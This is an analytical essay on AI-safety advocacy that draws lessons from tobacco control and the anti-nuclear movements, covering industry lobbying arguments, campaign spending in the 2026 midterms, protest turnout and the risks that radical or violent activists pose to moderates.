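In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum (2018) advises preventing misinformation before having to correct it. He bases this on experiments in which people heard that volatile chemicals had caused a fire and then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction when asked about it, but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. Baum therefore suggests reaching scholars, journalists and celebrities early, so that they don't spread mistakes to their audiences. He admits that this advice is more speculative than advice about correction, since few researchers have studied prevention.

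The advice also works better against false claims than against the tobacco strategy. Panzer's point was that the industry didn't have to deny anything. Teaching journalists the facts about AI would protect them from a claim like Steven Pinker's that nobody was trying to build general intelligence, which was plainly wrong when 45 projects were trying. It wouldn't help much against an executive who says the risks are serious and deserve further study before anyone legislates.

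### What AI companies argue instead

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines how the AI industry influences regulation. Regulatory capture means that a regulator or government comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The researchers drew up a list of 27 mechanisms that can lead to it, such as lobbying, hiring former officials, funding research and playing down risks. They searched for these mechanisms in 25 news articles collected by experts and 75 Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025.

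They counted 249 instances. The most common involved shaping public discussion, or ignoring and stretching laws on matters like privacy and copyright. Almost half of the articles contained an argument that the team read as a justification for capture. The most frequent argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about losing an AI race, came third.

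The count is rough. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might have settled them differently. The count also depended heavily on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of those the experts had collected and in 3% of the Reuters reports. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to show that any of these mechanisms changed a law.

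Their list of arguments is still informative, because none of the 11 is that AI's harms are unproven, though they counted playing down risks separately, as a mechanism. Companies seem to argue more about the cost of regulation than about the evidence for it, so a campaigner who has prepared only to defend the evidence of harm will not be ready to answer their main arguments.

Opponents of smoke-free rules predicted that restaurants would lose customers. Researchers compared sales-tax records from towns with and without the rules and found no overall loss. Once a few states have had AI transparency laws for a while, researchers could compare them with states that have none. But tobacco control offers no precedent for answering the national interest argument, because governments did not worry about falling behind China in making cigarettes.

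Birhane and colleagues also propose remedies drawn from tobacco control, including protecting academic research from company influence and setting binding rules for contact between officials and industry. These would help whichever argument the companies use.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, a network of political funds, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

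Advocates of stronger safeguards also had money, including Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million spent by industry-side funds in the election and $44.4 million by safety groups and populist critics of AI. Tobacco campaigners, by contrast, never outspent the cigarette companies or had similar backing from one.

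The industry's funds did badly. Leading the Future's largest general-election spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In the Transformer article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concludes that the industry's funds failed while safety funds "won big", and expects members of Congress to fear the industry less. Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that the industry's funds had begun to change tactics before the vote in the face of a bipartisan backlash.

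"Won big" needs some qualification. The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him. Bores lost, although the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, most Republicans backed by either side lost, as one would expect in a Democratic landslide regardless of who paid for the adverts. Hashim himself doubts that AI as an issue decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The results show that industry money couldn't buy a favourable outcome in a bad year for Republicans, but not that safety money could buy one in an ordinary year.

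### Doubt without a consensus to attack

The tobacco companies had to argue against established facts. By 1964 researchers could compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers, and most experts agreed on what the figures meant. Researchers can't make a similar comparison for superintelligence. Baum acknowledges that experts often disagree on which claims about it are false, so the word "misinformation" is hard to apply.

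This weakens the analogy, because a company that wanted to spread doubt about extinction from AI could quote sincere researchers instead of manufacturing doubt. Campaigners also can't reply, as climate campaigners do, that nearly all the experts agree. The evidence on AI may just be at an early stage, as the evidence on smoking was in 1953, but like people then, we can't know how later studies will come out.

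The analogy is much closer for harms that researchers can already measure. In March 2026 Meta and YouTube defended themselves in court against claims that they had designed addictive systems. Kayser-Bril reports that their experts called the evidence too weak to blame their products. This is very nearly the argument cigarette companies made, and researchers can study the health of the platforms' millions of users.

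Without a consensus, campaigners can also easily accuse the wrong people. Baum thinks intellectual scepticism is essential to research, yet he noted that Pinker resembled well-known political sceptics in being a senior scholar from an unrelated field with a large platform. In the same passage, he conceded that Pinker's motives were undocumented. Pointing out that Pinker's claim about general intelligence was false would have been enough. The suggestion about motives adds nothing to the correction and may lead other scholars with doubts to keep quiet. If the risk is smaller than campaigners believe, those scholars are the most likely to discover it.

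Oreskes and Conway could call people merchants of doubt because they had documents showing who had paid whom and what companies knew in private. Campaigners should have similar evidence before making the same accusation. Without it, they can still answer a sceptic's argument and ask the sceptic to disclose any funding.

### When companies publicise the risk themselves

Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy by playing up a future harm, whereas cigarette makers played down a present one. In his account, politicians in early 2023 were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the EU was negotiating rules that threatened profits. Executives then began to warn of human extinction, which made present harms look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they were building. By September 2023 the president of the European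 Commission was repeating the extinction warning and praising voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

The sequence is suggestive, and so is the fact that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed it. But Kayser-Bril has no evidence comparable to the tobacco papers, and he thinks it more likely that executives noticed how powerful the story was than that they planned it together. The worry is also older than the companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that could design better machines and the need to keep them under control. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that extinction warnings don't make present harms look small, at least to the public.

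Events in 2026 provide a better test. In September the leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Later that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, as Kayser-Bril would predict. On 30 November, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for binding law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists his proposals: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help build the next, and government power to block training or releases. A company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for all that.

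David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He suspects large laboratories of wanting strict rules because they can absorb fixed compliance costs that would ruin smaller competitors. Kayser-Bril, by contrast, suspects companies of talking about catastrophe to escape strict rules. Both suspicions are reasonable in general, but they can't both explain the same proposal.

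Philip Morris, the market leader in cigarettes, did roughly what Sacks describes when it supported a bill in the 2000s to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder to catch up with Marlboro. Leading anti-smoking groups also supported the bill, and Congress passed it in 2009. The law probably did suit Philip Morris, but it also banned most flavoured cigarettes and gave the regulator power over new products. Sacks could therefore be right about Anthropic's interests without having shown that the rules would be bad. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. If those models are dangerous, exempting their makers to protect competition would defeat the purpose of the rules, though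 legislators could make the cost of complying rise with a model's capabilities.

Companies' actions are better evidence of their motives than their publications. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which is a real but small sacrifice. Brockman's record is harder to interpret. He had been one of the largest donors to a network that campaigns for light regulation before he signed OpenAI's November memo calling for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory testing, and expects AI companies to soften their opposition. If such a bill comes to a vote, campaigners can compare the companies' public appeals with their lobbying records and donations.

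## Using protest: lessons from the anti-nuclear movements

Anti-smoking campaigners won mostly in courts and legislatures. Campaigners against nuclear weapons relied much more on mass protests and votes, and they faced governments that thought national survival depended on the weapons. The anti-nuclear campaigns are AI campaigners' closest precedent for protesting against a technology caught up in an arms race.

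### The Nuclear Freeze

In early 1980 the activist Randall Forsberg wrote a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007) points out that Jimmy Carter was still president, although people usually associate the campaign with fear of Ronald Reagan's arms build-up. On 12 June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York's Central Park, then the largest political demonstration in American history.

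Accounts of that year's non-binding state referendums on the freeze differ. The Nation reports that it passed in eight of nine states, while *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (Wittner, 2009) reports nine out of ten. Both are right if the lower figure covers only the November votes, in which Arizona alone voted against, since Wisconsin had already backed the freeze in September. David Cortright, a long-time disarmament campaigner, writes for the Kroc Institute that more than 18 million people voted and 60% were in favour.

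Forsberg's demand was conditional, since neither country had to stop unless the other did. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that hedged demands, such as asking AI companies to pause if all their rivals do, can rally only a limited number of people. The Freeze is a good counterexample. A conditional demand also lets campaigners answer the objection that stopping would let the other side win.

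### How much the Freeze changed

Reagan initially suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters, but he later told the protesters "I'm with you". His administration at first planned to "prevail" in a nuclear war, but Reagan came to call such a war unwinnable. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles.

Harrison, whose estimates come from a few hours' reading per case, puts the protests' counterfactual influence at 20–40 percentage points for Reagan's shift and 5–15 points for the treaties that followed. If protest could affect the treaties only by changing Reagan's position, the midpoints of these ranges (30 and 10) imply that his shift raised the chance of the treaties by about 33 points, because 30% of 33 is about 10. If the shift mattered more than that, the protesters also deserve more credit for the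 treaties.

Wittner gives the movement much more credit, saying it strengthened the resolve of Democrats in Congress and turned a president who had opposed every earlier nuclear arms treaty into a champion of abolition. Wittner also credits earlier protests with much of the 1963 ban on most nuclear testing, and the movement as a whole with making nuclear war politically unacceptable. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam because officials expected a terrible public reaction. Such testimony is rare. Meyer explains in *How to Save the World* that leaders prefer to claim the credit for policy changes, so memoirs and interviews are a poor way to detect a movement's influence. But Bundy was talking about public opinion, and the public might have been horrified even without an organised movement.

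A rival explanation is that Reagan himself sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. He and Gorbachev nearly agreed to do so at a 1986 summit in Reykjavik. According to The Nation, this wish is as well documented as his desire to co-opt the Freeze's popular appeal. In 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Public pressure could therefore have pushed him to act on something he already believed.

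Another explanation is Soviet policy, since no treaty was possible unless the Soviets were willing to sign one. Cortright replies that Reagan's language softened before Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The timing supports the claim that protesters changed Reagan's tone, but gives little support to the claim that they produced the treaty. Meyer thinks the return to arms control gave Gorbachev the leverage to continue his reforms, which would give the protesters an indirect role on the Soviet side too, but this adds another uncertain step to the argument.

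Howard Lisnoff, who canvassed door to door for the Freeze, thinks it achieved nothing. He complains in CounterPunch that it "made no demands on power", and remembers a worker from a nuclear submarine yard who happily signed the petition because signing required nothing of him. Lisnoff is wrong that Reagan ignored the campaign. His own article cites a 1983 headline in which Reagan called a freeze dangerous. His story about the submarine-yard worker is a better argument against the campaign. Polls found that up to 80% of Americans supported the Freeze, but nobody knows how many of them felt as the worker did. The large majorities who worry about AI may also include many people whose support is as shallow.

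The freeze never happened. Congress passed only weakened resolutions, military spending kept rising, and NATO put new missiles in Europe. Meyer finds that anti-nuclear movements typically win much less than they ask for and then shrink, because a simple demand no longer feels urgent once a government seems to be managing the problem. If Meyer is right, a modest federal AI law could lead many of PauseAI's supporters to leave, just as renewed arms talks did with the Freeze's supporters.

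### Harrison's other cases

| Outcome | Harrison's estimate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Specific British emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment towards cooling the planet | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift on nuclear weapons | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear power phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
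| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British experiment | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| US–Soviet nuclear treaties | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, 1990 | 1–10 |

The estimates are lowest where the outcome was an international agreement or the surrender of a strategic weapon. This is discouraging for a campaign that wants an international pause on a strategic technology, though Harrison alone made the estimates, and they may partly reflect what Harrison expected to find.

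The highest estimate is for Extinction Rebellion. Harrison credits its first year of protests with helping to persuade local councils to move their net-zero targets from 2050 to 2030, and with bringing about the national 2050 pledge one to three years early. The protests probably hastened the national pledge, which was coming anyway.

In Kazakhstan, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov led a movement against Soviet nuclear testing from 1989. It forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year, and the test site closed two years later. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Kazakhstan inherited a large nuclear arsenal, and by 1992 its president was talking about keeping it for a while. American and Soviet experts had already persuaded two US senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to set up a programme that provided money and technical help for dismantling such weapons. Kazakhstan had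 given up its arsenal by 1995. The protesters had made nuclear weapons unpopular at home, but Harrison's low estimate seems fair, since American diplomacy might have been enough on its own.

Germany's anti-nuclear movement had a political party, the Greens. A coalition that included them decided around 2000 to phase out nuclear power slowly, but Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives in 2010, which was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies. After the 2011 Fukushima meltdown in Japan, huge protests broke out and the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections. Merkel announced a moratorium and then a phase-out, which Germany completed in April 2023 despite the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. France kept its reactors after Fukushima, which suggests that the meltdown mattered so much in Germany because a movement and a party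 were ready to use it.

### Winning the wrong thing

Nuclear plants emit almost no carbon dioxide, and Germany closed its last ones while it was still burning coal. A commenter on Harrison's EA Forum post at first found it odd to learn from these protesters, thinking many of them were wrong, especially about nuclear power, GM crops and experiments to cool the planet. But the commenter reasoned that a movement with misguided goals can still have good tactics. Harrison agreed, and added that studying only movements one approves of would discard evidence about what works.

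If a tactic works equally well for good and bad causes, its success is no evidence that a campaign's cause is good. Harrison found that opponents of GM crops succeeded by talking about injustice and villains, with slogans like "Monsatan" for the seed company Monsanto, rather than by reasoning about risk. AI campaigners who copy them could win a policy without noticing that it does nothing for safety. Germany's experience also supports Leicht's worry about movements that can't change their demands, since the Greens had organised around opposing nuclear power long before climate change became the larger concern.

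### Whether protest needs a warning shot

Many of Harrison's cases had a warning shot. Hiroshima showed what nuclear weapons do, Fukushima showed the danger of reactors, and the discovery of the ozone hole alarmed people about CFCs. But no accident or attack set off the Freeze. It came 35 years after Hiroshima, and the recent changes were political, as arms talks broke down and officials spoke of fighting a nuclear war. Meyer argues that anti-nuclear movements generally grow when experts and politicians are openly divided, because the losing side turns to the public. AI met this condition by late 2026, when laboratory heads and a presidential adviser openly disagreed about slowing down.

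The movement against GM crops is the clearest case of one that grew without a warning shot. Nobody had shown that the crops harmed anyone, and in the mid-1980s most Europeans hardly knew what they were. Then in March 1996 the British "mad cow disease" scandal broke and the first GM crops arrived in Europe, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. National governments began banning crops that the EU had approved, supermarkets removed GM ingredients, and by 1999 Europe had stopped approving new GM crops.

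Harrison concludes that a trigger event needn't involve the technology in question, since neither mad cow disease nor Dolly the sheep had anything to do with GM crops. The most likely connection is trust, because the British government had assured people that beef was safe. A sceptic could reply that there is alarming news every year, so anyone looking back at a shift in opinion will find a trigger for it.

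AI had a better candidate in September 2026, because the reaction came within days. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic and posted a warning that AI could kill everyone. Over a hundred million people reportedly read it within a day. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how the resignation drew public attention to AI safety. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's British branch, whose first protest in 2023 had two participants. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon agreed to appear with Coxon at an event, according to *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026).

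Other researchers had resigned over safety before, and few people noticed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that the public wasn't yet ready to respond, and that the hack of Hugging Face and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics changed that. If so, the hack mattered as a warning shot, but people acted on their unease only after someone resigned. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon didn't tell people what to do. PauseAI already had an answer, which may be why so many people joined it.

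Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had feared AI long before joining the industry and timed the announcement with help from a network of like-minded people. Even if this is true, the resignation can still be a trigger event. Rosa Parks was an experienced activist when police arrested her in 1955, and organisers in Montgomery had been looking for a suitable case. Goertzel's claim would matter more to politicians deciding whether the alarm was spontaneous.

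### Who turned up in 2026

Signing up is much easier than marching. Torrez counted about two dozen protesters at a San Francisco rally nine days after Coxon's resignation (*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). The walkout on 20 October took place in 50 American cities, but KQED again found only about two dozen people at the San Francisco site (*‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). Both protests were on working days. In July, before the resignation, hundreds had marched between the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco*, 2026).

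The London protests did grow. A PauseAI protest in summer 2025 drew a few dozen people. The February 2026 march peaked at about 300, though the organisers counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. November's rally may have reached 1,000. A crowd of that size is a thousandth of the one in Central Park, and amounts to only one marcher for every twenty new supporters even if "tens of thousands" means just 20,000.

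The London protests also attracted a wider range of people. PauseAI organised the February march with Pull the Plug, which a former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion had set up a few months earlier to demand legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes illustrators angry about copied work, people worried about data centres' water use, and a computer scientist who feared extinction. The protesters its reporter asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, that week's biggest AI story, hadn't been following it. For the march on 5 December, which Mills says drew hundreds, Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered separate blocs for climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student groups. By contrast, the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a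 few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

Small protests may still be worthwhile. Harrison found no anti-GM protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups of activists got plenty of media coverage by occupying Monsanto's offices in superhero costumes and undressing at the World Food Summit. But the anti-GM campaign also had the support of Green parties in several governments, and each country could ban the crops on its own. A pause on advanced AI has little support in government so far, and most countries can't impose one on American or Chinese companies.

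### The radical flank effect

When marches stay small, some activists turn to more confrontational methods. The radical flank effect is the help or harm these activists bring to a movement's moderates. They can help by drawing attention to the issue or making the moderates look reasonable, but they can also do harm by making the whole movement look dangerous.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group itself declared that it had failed. But in its research, the lab credits the group with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which moderate groups won real changes in policy.

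Leicht accepts that radicals can help, but only if people can clearly tell them from the moderates. Drivers blocked by Insulate Britain were unlikely to confuse it with a housing charity. AI groups are much harder to tell apart. PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race have similar names and share speakers. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Nate Soares, the president of a long-established AI safety research institute, both spoke at the March protest in San Francisco.

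AI activists have mostly used peaceful tactics. In 2025 a handful of them went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices in California, Britain and India. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind after finding a one-day PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. He later organised the March protest. In November 2026, police arrested protesters at Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company's shares began trading (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). PauseAI forbids breaking the law, which gives it some distance from actions like that.

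Violence is a bigger danger to the moderates. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist linked to Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a list of AI executives' home addresses in his bag. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally", but it couldn't have prevented the association because anyone can post on the server. Within two days police also arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house, but they reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

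Nobody has measured how the attack affected support for AI safety. PauseAI gained a surge of new members five months later, so the attack didn't stop the group from growing, though it might have grown faster otherwise. A Social Change Lab review of research on other movements found that violent protest is less successful than peaceful protest at changing policy and opinion. Opponents of GM crops destroyed fields without losing their mainstream allies, and the number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. But AI safety advocates, unlike the opponents of GM crops, have many allies inside the companies they are trying to influence. An attack on executives' homes could alienate those allies and also puts them in danger.

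Some organisations have tried to meet Leicht's condition by cutting ties. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, hired the broadcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.
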